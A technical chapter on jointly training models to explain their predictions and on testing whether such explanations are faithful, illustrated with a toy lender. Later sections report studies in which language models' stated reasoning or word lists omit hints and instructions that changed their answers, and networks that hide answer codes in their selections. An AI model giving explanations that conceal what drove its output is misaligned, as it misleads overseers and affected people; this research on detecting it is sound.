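*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) divides a text model into two networks. A selector takes the whole text and picks out a rationale, and a predictor receives only the words in it. If the toy lender used this method on loan officers' notes, the selector might keep "missed two payments" from a long note about an applicant. The rest of the note could then affect the prediction only by influencing which words the selector kept.

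Training needs ordinary labels but no examples of good rationales. The selector gives each word a probability, and the algorithm uses these probabilities to draw a random selection. The predictor makes its prediction from the selected words, and the algorithm computes

cost = squared error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch occurs wherever a selected word stands next to an unselected one. Three consecutive words from the middle of a text create two switches, while three scattered words create six. In one of the experiments λ₂ was twice λ₁, so the total penalty would be 7λ₁ for the phrase and 15λ₁ for the scattered words. These penalties favour short phrases, and the squared error discourages dropping words that the predictor needs.

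Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss, but each word is either in the rationale or out of it, so the loss has no slope with respect to the selection. Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few selections for each text and adjusted the selector to make those with lower loss more likely. A text of 100 words has about 10³⁰ possible selections, so adjustments based on a few samples are noisy. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) warns about this high variance. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the Gumbel trick, a smooth approximation to random sampling, to make the same model train faster and more reliably.

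The main test used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. The model used only a few selected words from each review, yet its error was close to that of a network that read the full text. About 96% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance, compared with 81% for words selected by attention weights. For palate, the figures were 80% and 65%. These percentages measure agreement with people, so they are evidence that the rationales are plausible.

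The beer results also depended on careful data selection. Reviewers who like a beer's taste tend to like its appearance, so words about taste can help predict the appearance rating. To limit this, Lei and colleagues trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen because their ratings were less correlated. A lender whose applicants often have several problems at once would face the same difficulty and might have too few records to select this way.

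Selecting words can even help when a text is full of irrelevant detail. In a second test, the model retrieved similar questions from a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The test measured mean average precision, which is higher when the similar questions rank near the top. Rationales containing 11.6% of the words scored 54.6, compared with 53.0 for the full question bodies. People had annotated candidates for only 400 questions, so the difference is weak evidence of an improvement, but the rationales clearly kept most of the useful information.

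### Finding a subset that is enough

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, let the predictor see everything and trained it to name a small part of the input that would have been enough. Their network has two outputs, a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each input. The inputs that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The network then processes the case a second time with the other inputs masked, meaning that other values replace them. The total loss has three parts:

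total loss = prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss

The faithfulness loss is high if masking changes the prediction. The size loss is the sum of the input scores, and without it the network could select every input. Like the selector model, this model needs only ordinary labels, but the second pass roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

Whether a subset is sufficient depends on what replaces the masked features. Suppose the toy lender rejects applicants with a default probability above 50%, and one applicant has high debt and missed payments. If masked features become 0, high debt alone is not sufficient, because the probability falls to 27%. If masked features become 1, the lender rejects this applicant even with both features masked, so the smallest sufficient subset is empty. Bassan and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of masking: fixed values, random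 values, and small changes chosen to alter the prediction as much as possible.

The table shows results for the third kind on images and for fixed values on text. The last column gives the share of test cases in which the prediction stayed the same after masking.

| Task | Change in accuracy | Share of input selected | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | +0.15% | 1.4% | 99.3% |
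| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | −1.96% | 13.0% | 90.4% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | −4.7% | 0.5% | 80.9% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | −0.89% | 29.0% | 98.1% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | −0.32% | 39.0% | 95.9% |

The method worked well on text and digits. On ImageNet it reduced accuracy substantially, and for about a fifth of the images the selected pixels were still not enough to determine the prediction. Bassan and colleagues note that lower values of λ and ξ could preserve accuracy but might make the explanations worse.

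The main advantage of joint training over post-hoc methods is speed. Finding the smallest sufficient subset for a finished network is computationally hard, and the post-hoc methods in the comparison took about two to four and a half minutes per ImageNet image. The jointly trained network produced its subset in a fraction of a millisecond.

### Coefficients that change from case to case

A rationale shows which words the predictor used but not how it used them, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, point out. Their own design gives every input a coefficient:

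f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x)

Each hᵢ is an input or a concept computed from the inputs, and θᵢ is its coefficient. A self-explaining network can capture interactions between inputs because it calculates new coefficients for each case, whereas a linear model uses the same ones for every case.

This freedom creates a problem because different coefficients can produce the same predictions. The toy black box's score, −2 + D + M + 2DM, can be written as −2 + (1 + M)D + (1 + D)M, which gives an applicant with both problems coefficients of 2 for debt and 2 for missed payments. It can also be written as −2 + (1 + 2M)D + M, which gives the same applicant coefficients of 3 and 1. The prediction loss is the same for both versions, so it can't be used to choose between them.

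The explanation loss compares the coefficients with the slopes of the score. For raw inputs it is

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes with each input. If D and M could vary smoothly, both slopes would be 3 for the applicant with both problems. The distance from (3, 3) to (2, 2) is about 1.4, and the distance to (3, 1) is 2, so this loss favours equal coefficients. It cannot reach zero here, because the two coefficients have to add up to 4 to give the right score. A high weight on this loss pushes the network to behave like a linear model in the neighbourhood of each case.

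The explanation loss is meant to make explanations stable, so that two almost identical applicants receive almost identical explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP often lacked this stability even when the prediction barely changed, as did their own network when they trained it without the explanation loss.

No extra labels are needed. For tables, the concepts can be the columns. For images, the network learns its own concepts, which users have to interpret by looking at the training images that activate each one most strongly.

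On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% with a weight of 0 to 98.7% with a weight of 1, the highest tested. Errors per 10,000 digits rose from 89 to about 130. On some datasets, a moderate weight improved accuracy. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores, the network reached 82.02% accuracy, against 78.54% for logistic regression. This result shows the benefit of flexible coefficients, but not how much accuracy is lost by using them, because the comparison didn't include a strong black-box model.

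### Learning from reasons that people wrote

Developers who want explanations in sentences usually need example sentences to train the explainer on. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write why a photograph shows a particular species of bird. They used the same photographs as the concept-bottleneck experiments, each with five descriptions written by people.

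A description may be accurate without explaining the label. "A large bird with a white neck and black back" fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, and the grebe's red eye is needed to tell them apart. The training loss therefore had two parts. One rewarded the network for predicting the next word of the human descriptions. The other rewarded it according to the probability that a separate classifier, given only the generated sentence, assigned to the correct species. This classifier was weak, identifying the correct species from the human descriptions only 22% of the time.

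Hendricks and colleagues' model is a post-hoc explainer, although they describe it as joint. They trained only the network that writes the sentences and left the image classifier, which was already 84% accurate, unchanged. They say that the sentences justify a label by pointing to visible evidence and do not describe how the classifier chose that label.

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) changed the predictor. Their networks, which also appear in Camburu's thesis, label a pair of sentences and write a reason for the label. The reasons used for training came from 6,325 paid workers, and quality was hard to control. The team replaced 11% of the reasons because they followed empty templates such as "Just because [the first sentence] doesn't mean [the second]", and about 10% of the final reasons were still wrong or incomplete.

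In the first design, one shared network encodes both sentences. A classifier uses this encoding to choose a label, and a second component uses the encoding and the label to write a reason. The total loss is

α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy on validation data. On the test data, the jointly trained network's label accuracy was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same network trained without reasons. The difference is well within the variation between training runs. But when the jointly trained network chose the correct label, its reason was correct only about 35% of the time.

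The second design reverses the order. One network writes a reason, and another, trained separately, chooses the label from that reason alone. Accuracy fell to about 81.7% with the better of two reason-writing networks, while the share of correct reasons rose to 64%. The shares of correct reasons come from about 100 hand-checked examples, enough to show that the reasons improved but not exactly by how much.

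Written reasons also make some shortcuts harder to use. A network given only the second sentence of each pair predicted the right label for 66 of 100 examples, because certain words tend to go with certain labels. A similar network trained to write reasons produced correct ones for only about 7 of 100. Checking the reasons can therefore expose a model that relies on such patterns.

A lender would find this kind of data harder to collect. Past records show who defaulted but rarely why. Loan officers may have written down reasons for refusing applicants, but those explain the officers' decisions, and a network trained on them would learn to write explanations like the officers'.

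### Predicting with Shapley values

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViaSHAP, a network that outputs a contribution for each feature and adds these up to make its prediction. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) applied the idea to a small foundation model called ShapPFN, which adds a base score to the sum.

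In both models, as in an additive model, the contributions add up to the score. But the network uses the whole record to calculate each contribution, so high debt can contribute different amounts to different applicants' scores. No single curve shows how debt affects risk, so the lender cannot correct the model by redrawing a curve.

Contributions can have the correct sum without being meaningful. Consider the toy applicant with high debt and missed payments, whose score is 2. The average score of all applicants is −0.5, so the contributions of the two features must add up to 2.5. The network could assign 2.5 to debt and 0 to missed payments, or 1.25 to each. Both splits produce the same score and therefore the same prediction loss.

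To choose between them, training adds a consistency loss. Training hides some of the features and fills in their values from randomly chosen records. The loss then compares the network's average prediction on these inputs with the base score plus the contributions of the visible features. Suppose only high debt is visible. Half of the random records show missed payments, so the average prediction is (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5. The average is also 0.5 when only missed payments are visible.

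| Split (debt, missed payments) | Visible feature | Base plus contribution | Average prediction | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | Debt | 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| (2.5, 0) | Missed payments | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1.25, 1.25) | Debt | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| (1.25, 1.25) | Missed payments | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

ShapPFN multiplies each squared difference by

(F − 1) / (C(F, s) × s × (F − s))

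where F is the number of features, s is the number visible, and C(F, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of F. With two features and one visible, this is 1/(2 × 1 × 1) = 0.5. Averaging over the two cases gives

(0.5 × 2.25 + 0.5 × 1)/2 = 0.81

for the first split, and

(0.5 × 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.0625)/2 = 0.03

for the second. The consistency loss therefore strongly favours the even split, which is also the one that Shapley values give.

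The remaining 0.03 comes from the interaction. Contributions of 1 each would match both averages, but they would give the applicant a score of 1.5 instead of 2. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network with the lowest possible consistency loss outputs exact Shapley values, but their proof assumes that this loss reaches zero. In the toy example, the loss can reach zero only if the network drops the interaction. Developers therefore need to measure how closely a real network's contributions match its Shapley values.

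### How ViaSHAP and ShapPFN performed

Neither method needs labels for its explanations. Alkhatib and colleagues tested ViaSHAP on 25 datasets with several network designs. The best design, which learns a curve for each connection between units, had a higher average rank than XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, but the difference was not statistically significant. Standard networks did significantly worse than this design. None of the models was tuned, so the comparison does not show how ViaSHAP would do against well-tuned trees.

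The contributions usually agreed well with the Shapley values of the same network. In the default version, their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.97 across the datasets, where 1 means that the two explanations have the same proportions. Leaving out the final step, which converts the sum into a probability, improved the agreement significantly. For 1,000 predictions on a dataset of incomes, ViaSHAP took 0.003 seconds, while KernelSHAP, a common form of SHAP, took 57 seconds.

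Sena and Azevedo pretrained ShapPFN on 256,000 artificial tables. They compared it with NanoTabPFN, which has the same base network but no explanation parts, and with a version of ShapPFN trained without the consistency loss. The AUCs are averages over 45 datasets. The last column gives R² on 14 of those datasets, which is the share of the variation in KernelSHAP's values that the network's own contributions account for.

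| Model | AUC | Agreement with KernelSHAP (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| NanoTabPFN | 0.848 | – |
| ShapPFN without the consistency loss | 0.837 | 0.18 |
| ShapPFN | 0.848 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.851 | – |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.872 | – |

Requiring the prediction to be a sum of contributions lowered the AUC by 0.011, and adding the consistency loss reversed the drop. It also turned the contributions from poor estimates of the Shapley values into very good ones. Sena and Azevedo had used eight of the 45 datasets for tuning, but the other 37 show the same pattern. Pretraining took about 3,000 seconds instead of 250. After that, explaining 50 cases took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP.

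The high agreement is less certain for tables with many features. KernelSHAP is slow on such tables, so the test used 14 datasets with few features, and the artificial tables used in pretraining had only two to five.

ShapPFN still trails TabPFN v2, a much larger foundation model, by 0.024 in AUC. The consistency loss probably doesn't cause the gap, because NanoTabPFN trails by the same amount without it. A full-size ShapPFN might close the gap, but a lender that needs a model now would have to accept the lower AUC. TabPFN v2 is also no longer the strongest baseline.

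### When joint training helps accuracy and when it hurts

DARPA's managers suggested that learning to explain improves a system's performance by giving it extra supervision. *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire* (Tang and Surdeanu, 2022) provides some of the clearest support for this. Its model identifies the relation between two names in a sentence. One part marks the important words, such as "born in" in "John was born in France", and another identifies the relation from those words alone.

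For some sentences, simple rules supplied the correct words to mark. For the rest, the model had to learn which words to mark from the relation labels, much as a selector does. With about four rules for each type of relation, accuracy improved considerably on the CoNLL04 dataset. On TACRED, a much larger dataset, accuracy with about seven rules per type matched that of a strong ordinary model. A plausible reason for the difference is that extra guidance helps more when labels are scarce. The *e-SNLI* result fits this explanation, because the written reasons could add little to 570,000 labels.

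An explanation loss can also improve predictions without any new information from people. To isolate its effect, Alkhatib and colleagues trained ViaSHAP's network design as an ordinary classifier. ViaSHAP had a higher AUC than this classifier on 15 of the 25 datasets, a lower AUC on six and the same AUC on four. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. This may be because the network has to make sensible predictions from partly hidden records, which discourages it from relying on accidental patterns in complete ones.

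However, the median gain in AUC was only 0.001, and most of the average gain came from one dataset, PC2, on which the ordinary network did worse than chance. On Heloc, a dataset about home-equity credit, ViaSHAP's AUC was slightly lower, at 0.788 against 0.793. A lender has little reason to expect the consistency loss to improve its predictions, or to make them much worse at a moderate weight.

Accuracy falls when the explanation leaves out something the predictor needs. In the second *e-SNLI* design, the label network had no access to the original sentences, so any mistake or omission in the explanation could lead to a wrong label. The design lost about two percentage points of accuracy, which may be worth accepting if the alternative is a network whose explanations are mostly wrong.

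A high weight can do damage too. When Sena and Azevedo tuned ShapPFN, they found that raising the weight on the consistency loss reduced the AUC:

| Weight | AUC | Cosine similarity to KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.979 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.777 | 0.890 |

In ShapPFN, the explanations did not improve at higher weights and eventually got worse. ViaSHAP's weight could be set much higher, with little change in AUC until it passed about 200. The two scales are not comparable, because ShapPFN also multiplies each squared difference by a factor that can be very small when there are many features.

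The toy example shows one way in which a high weight can hurt. The black box's score is −0.5 ± 1 ± 1 ± 0.5, and the last term is the interaction. Suppose a network learns an interaction of size c instead of 0.5. If it divides the points as well as possible, its consistency loss is c²/8. Using squared error for the predictions, the total loss is

(0.5 − c)² + weight × c²/8

which is lowest when c = 4/(8 + weight). With a weight of 1, the network learns an interaction of 0.44, and the predicted risk for applicants with both problems is 87%, close to the correct 88%. With a weight of 50, the interaction shrinks to 0.07 and the predicted risk falls to 83%. The network has almost become the additive model without a pair term. This effect may account for part of ShapPFN's decline, although the worse explanations at a weight of 50 suggest that training also became harder.

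Masking can cause further losses if it produces unrealistic inputs. Alkhatib and colleagues normally replace hidden features with their average values. When they used values from random records instead, the AUC fell on 13 of 14 datasets. ShapPFN uses random records without this problem. On handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that replacing hidden pixels with zeros lowered accuracy by 1.26%, while random values raised it by 0.36%. Developers therefore need to test the choice for each model.

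A lender can measure the effect of the explanation loss by training the same network twice, once with the chosen weight and once with a weight of 0. This comparison helps set the weight, but it does not replace a comparison with the best black box. ShapPFN, for example, performs no worse than the same network trained without the explanation loss, but still performs worse than TabPFN v2.

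## Checking whether a jointly trained explanation is faithful

Training a network with and without its explanation loss shows how the loss affects accuracy. Faithfulness needs a separate test, because two networks trained together can reach a low loss in ways their developers did not intend.

### A selection that carries the answer

Suppose a selector and a predictor learn to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Nearly every review contains both "the" and "a". The selector processes the whole review, so it could classify the sentiment itself, then select only "the" in positive reviews and only "a" in negative ones. The predictor would learn to predict "positive" from "the" and "negative" from "a". Its accuracy could be perfect, although neither word is related to the quality of the film.

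The usual penalties even encourage this code. With the penalties from Lei and colleagues' experiment, a meaningful three-word rationale such as "a wonderful film" receives a penalty of seven units, while "the" alone receives five.

Researchers call this failure encoding. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved that joint training can favour it. If the inputs together fully determine the label, there are at least as many inputs as possible labels, and each extra selected input adds to the penalty, the best solution selects at most one input per case. Images of handwritten digits easily meet the second condition, with 784 pixels and ten labels. When Jethani and colleagues had L2X, an existing method, select a single pixel from each image, its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits.

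Training a new predictor on the selected pixels would not expose the code, because the new predictor would learn it too. A predictor trained on complete images is also unreliable for this check, because it was not trained on images that are mostly blank. Jethani and colleagues instead use EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on random subsets, with each input hidden half the time regardless of its value. In the review example, "the" would be visible about as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the evaluator would not learn to predict the label from it.

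The table shows how often each method's selections led to the right digit, first with the method's own predictor and then with the evaluator.

| Method | Own predictor | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Jethani and colleagues' fix, REAL-X, trains the predictor only on random subsets of the inputs, while the selector learns to choose inputs that this predictor can use. The predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code from them. BASE-X is the fairest comparison because it uses the same optimisation method but trains the two parts together. The difference of 30 percentage points between REAL-X and BASE-X is strong evidence that separating the training helps.

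The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the evaluator, which is only slightly better than guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether each method's selection contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next method's was 2.29.

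Networks that output coefficients instead of selections can also encode the prediction in their explanations. Jethani and colleagues warn that such a network could compute the prediction first and then output coefficients that produce it.

### Leaving out the input that directs the decision

A selection can mislead even when every selected input matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting which patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes heart scans informative, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector could use troponin to decide which image to mark but not mark troponin itself. A doctor would then see the relevant image but not why it was relevant. On artificial data with this structure, the jointly trained selectors included the feature that determines which others matter only 24% to 62% of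 the time, while REAL-X always included it.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers this case as well as the simpler codes. A selection is encoding if

P(label | selected values, and the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | selected values)

In other words, the selector's choice helps predict the label beyond what the selected values reveal.

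Suppose the toy lender rejects applicants who have both high debt and missed payments and accepts all others. A selector that may mark only one feature marks debt for applicants the lender will reject and missed payments for everyone else. Half of all applicants with high debt have also missed payments, so high debt alone implies a 50% chance of rejection. Given that the selector marked debt, the chance is 100%, so the selection is encoding.

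EVAL-X can be scored as the evaluator's log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × encoding

The encoding term measures how much information the selector's choice adds about the label once the selected values are known. Puli and colleagues set α to 20. For the toy lender, three ways of selecting features give these scores:

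| Selection | EVAL-X | Encoding | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt if rejected, otherwise missed payments | −0.35 | 0.35 | −7.3 |
| Always debt | −0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Both problems if rejected, otherwise one problem the applicant does not have | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EVAL-X gives the best score to the selection that contains all the necessary information, but unlike STRIPE-X, it can't distinguish the code from a selector that always marks debt. Guessing from the overall rejection rate of 25% would score −0.56, so a STRIPE-X score below that is a sign of encoding.

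Puli and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Only a selection without encoding can achieve the best possible EVAL-X score, but a selection with encoding can still beat one without it that falls short of the best score. This matters when developers limit the number of inputs to keep explanations short, because the limit may prevent any selection from achieving the best score.

REAL-X fails under such a limit. In one experiment, each image had four patches, and the colour of the left side determined which of two animal pictures on the right set the label. When Puli and colleagues allowed REAL-X to select one patch, it always chose the relevant animal and omitted the colour. EVAL-X scored this selection at −0.41, better than the −0.61 it gave a selector that always marked the same animal patch. STRIPE-X reversed the order, with scores of −0.87 and −0.61. However, STRIPE-X relies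 on trained models to estimate the encoding term, so with α at 20, even a small estimation error can give a faithful selection a bad score.

### Cheaper checks for hidden codes

Camburu suggests rerunning the whole model on only the words it selected. Suppose a model marks only "very" in reviews that contain "very good". When it receives only "very", it no longer detects "very good", so its prediction changes. This shows that it had relied on a word it did not select. However, passing this check is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. If the model from the first example receives only "the", the selector can mark only that word, and the model will probably predict "positive" again.

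Developers can also forbid words that would make convenient codes. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, trained an explainer together with a simple machine reader, which had to guess a classifier's prediction from a few words the explainer selected. They banned stopwords (common words such as "the" and "a"), and by the end of training they hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer for most examples. They then gave people 200 selections from each of two tasks.

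On film reviews, people recovered the classifier's prediction 97% of the time from about three words, nearly as often as the machine reader. On sentence pairs, people succeeded only 58% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the machine reader. People did better, at 72%, with words chosen by the classifier's attention weights. The explainer and the machine reader had probably found a code in ordinary words. A large gap between human and machine readers is therefore a warning of such a code, but a small gap does not show that the classifier used the selected words.

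### Fluent reasons for a label computed another way

A network that writes its reasons can give unfaithful ones without using any code. In the joint design from *e-SNLI*, neither the label loss nor the explanation loss measures whether the sentence describes how the network chose the label. A lender's network could reject applicants for their postcode but write "missed payments" because loan officers had usually written that about similar applicants.

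*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that the reasoning behind a language model's prediction is usually unknown, so researchers cannot compare the written explanation with it directly. Instead, they change the input and check whether the effect on the prediction is what the explanation implies.

The toy lender can use this test on its letter, which cites only high debt. Removing the high debt sharply lowers the applicant's risk, which is consistent with the letter. But removing the missed payments, which the letter leaves out, lowers it by the same amount. The lender would not find this omission if it changed only the cited feature.

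The lender should compare probabilities as well as decisions. If it rejected everyone with a risk above 20%, removing the high debt would not change the decision, because the remaining risk is 27%. Comparing only decisions could therefore lead the lender to conclude, wrongly, that debt had no influence.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for influences that an explanation leaves out. The software inserts a word or short phrase that changes the model's label, then checks whether the model's new reason mentions the insertion. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second is "A tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence changed the label from neutral to contradiction, but the new reason, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

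They tested four model designs on three datasets. In the worst design for each dataset, the search found an unmentioned insertion that changed the label for 37% of sentence pairs, 52% of pairs in which one sentence violates common sense, and 59% of commonsense questions. These figures depend on how thoroughly the software searches, so they are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. It tried only a few words in a few positions, and a longer search would probably find more failures. When the search did change the label, the reason left out the insertion 49% to 88% of the time, depending on the design and dataset.

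An inserted word could also change the label indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not test it. Even then, an explanation that omits the word is a poor guide to the model's behaviour, because the label would have been different without that word.

Their other test builds a new input from the reason alone. One model explained a neutral label by writing that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave the model the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it labelled the second sentence as following from the first. The stated reason was therefore not enough to produce the original label. The software could build new inputs for only about 40% to 45% of the sentence pairs, and roughly a fifth of those inputs received a different label.

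None of the four designs produced consistently more faithful reasons than the others. They differed in whether one model was trained to produce both the label and the reason or separate models were used, and in whether the reason was written before or after the label was chosen. A lender therefore can't assume that any of these designs makes written reasons faithful.

### Searching for contradictory reasons

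A model may also generate explanations that contradict each other. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for such contradictions in the *e-SNLI* design that generates an explanation and then predicts the label from that explanation alone.

The researchers first trained a second network to work backwards from a reason to a sentence that might have prompted it. For each reason the original model gave, their software wrote a contradictory one, for instance by deleting "not". The backwards network proposed a new second sentence, and the researchers checked whether the original model responded with the contradictory reason. For a picture of a man snowboarding, the model first wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" and later "Snowboarding is not done outside".

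Starting from 9,824 test cases, the search found 540 different pairs of contradictory reasons. People judged 82% of a sample of the new sentences to be realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions. Camburu and colleagues had found none when they checked examples by hand, so a lender should not rely on reading a few dozen explanations to find contradictions.

A contradiction between two reasons does not prove that either is unfaithful. A model that answers questions about a photograph might detect a dog when asked about animals but fail to detect it when asked about huskies. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" could then both describe its computation accurately, even though the model recognises dogs inconsistently. Consistency does not prove faithfulness either, because a network that always rejects people by postcode could give missed payments as the reason every time.

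### Hints in the reasoning of language models

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, which can look like a record of how they reached the answer. Puli and colleagues tested a simpler kind of explanation by asking Meta's Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. In one review, the writer called their day "resplendent" and the film "hollow". The review ended either with "That is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 listed only "hollow" with the first ending and only "resplendent" with the second, so the ending had clearly influenced it. Yet its lists left out the ending in more than 70% of the reviews.

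Another common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. If a model answers B without the hint and A with "Hint: A", a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. The test measures how often the reasoning mentions the hint when the answer changes. If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the model mentions it in 60 of those 200, the rate is 30%. Answers can also vary by chance, so the tester should run each version of a question several times.

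Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, cite Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* among the evidence that language models do not reliably explain themselves. They also showed Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, a few examples and then asked it how its response would change without a particular hint or instruction. Its replies were completely correct only 14% to 18% of the time across three tasks. This is harder than mentioning a hint, because the model also has to predict how it would respond without it.

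### Training models to describe themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain their own behaviour, using existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers for training. The models learned to describe what their internal features represent, how their internal activity affects the output, and which parts of the input influence it. After training on only tens of thousands of examples, they could answer some new questions of these kinds. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. The explanations can be only as reliable as the interpretability methods that supplied the training answers.

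A model's behaviour may also change while it learns to explain itself, which would leave the training explanations out of date. Guo and colleagues studied whether the model then describes its old behaviour or its new behaviour. They first recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and turned each pair into an explanation such as "the response would change to B". They then trained the model on

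total loss = explanation loss + λ × behaviour loss

The behaviour loss penalises changes from the original model's answers, and λ was 1 in the main experiments. The model's answers still changed somewhat, but the explanations it was trained on continued to describe the original answers.

On new questions, the trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviours required different explanations, the model described its current behaviour 79% of the time. This figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests.

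One possible explanation is that the new behaviour was easier to predict. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to explain the changed model. The copy's explanations matched the changed model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, well below the 88% for the changed model's own explanations.

They also copied internal activity from one prompt to another and measured the effects on the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the trained model, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the behaviour loss and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the trained model uses some of the same computation for its answer and its explanation. The evidence was weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, because the correlation appeared only when activity was copied in one direction.

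The result depends on how the model is trained. Without the behaviour loss, the explanations matched the model's original behaviour better than its current behaviour. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the explanations, the advantage for current behaviour disappeared if 60% or fewer were correct. Yet the advantage remained when they used explanations of a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, although the match with Qwen's current behaviour fell to 69%. Higher learning rates increased the advantage, even though they changed the model's behaviour more. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain when the effect occurs.

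The more practical limitation is that each model learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of cue. The person asking has to name the cue, and the model does not report other influences. A lender who wants to know whether missed payments changed a decision can get a more reliable answer by removing them from the input and running the model again than by asking the model. Self-explanation would be most valuable for influences the lender has not thought of, but these experiments did not test those.

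The training also needs examples in which the behaviour changes. Removing an instruction almost never made the model start refusing a request, so the model never learned to predict that outcome. Nobody yet knows whether such explanations would remain faithful in a model that had learned to deceive.

### A test protocol

The lender should run these tests on applicants it did not use for training. To test an explanation of the model, it should score selections against the model's predictions, not against who defaulted. It should also change one fact at a time and keep the altered records realistic.

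| Explanation | Test | Failure | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected inputs | Score them with an evaluator trained on random subsets | Accuracy is far below that of the model's own predictor | Train the predictor on random subsets, as in REAL-X |
| A limited number of selected inputs | Calculate STRIPE-X as well | The score is worse than guessing from the overall rates | Allow more inputs, then retrain the selector |
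| Written reason | Change a fact that the reason cites | The predicted probability hardly moves | Remove that claim, or retrain on reasons that match the model's responses to such changes |
| Written reason | Change facts that it does not cite | The prediction changes and the new reason omits the change | Add the missing influence to the training reasons |
| Written reason | Search for contradictory reasons about the same facts | The model gives both | Find out whether the reason or the prediction is wrong before retraining |
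| Language model's reasoning | Add a hint that changes the answer | The reasoning does not mention the hint | Stop using the reasoning as evidence of what influenced the answer |

The evaluator is imperfect, so the lender should first check its accuracy on complete records. If accuracy is a few points lower on the selections, the evaluator itself may be the cause, but a fall almost to the level of guessing, like L2X's, is a clear failure.

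For the tests of written reasons, the lender should decide in advance how many failures it will accept. Even if it finds none in 300 randomly chosen cases, the true failure rate could be about 1%. After any retraining, the lender should repeat all the relevant tests on new cases, because a model can learn to pass tests that use the changes it saw in training. If the model still fails, the lender should not give its explanations to applicants as the reasons for a decision.

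## Adding an explainer to a finished model

A lender may already have an accurate model that it doesn't want to retrain. It can keep that model and add a post-hoc explainer. This doesn't change the model's accuracy, but the explanations may not faithfully reflect how the model works and may take a lot of computing time.

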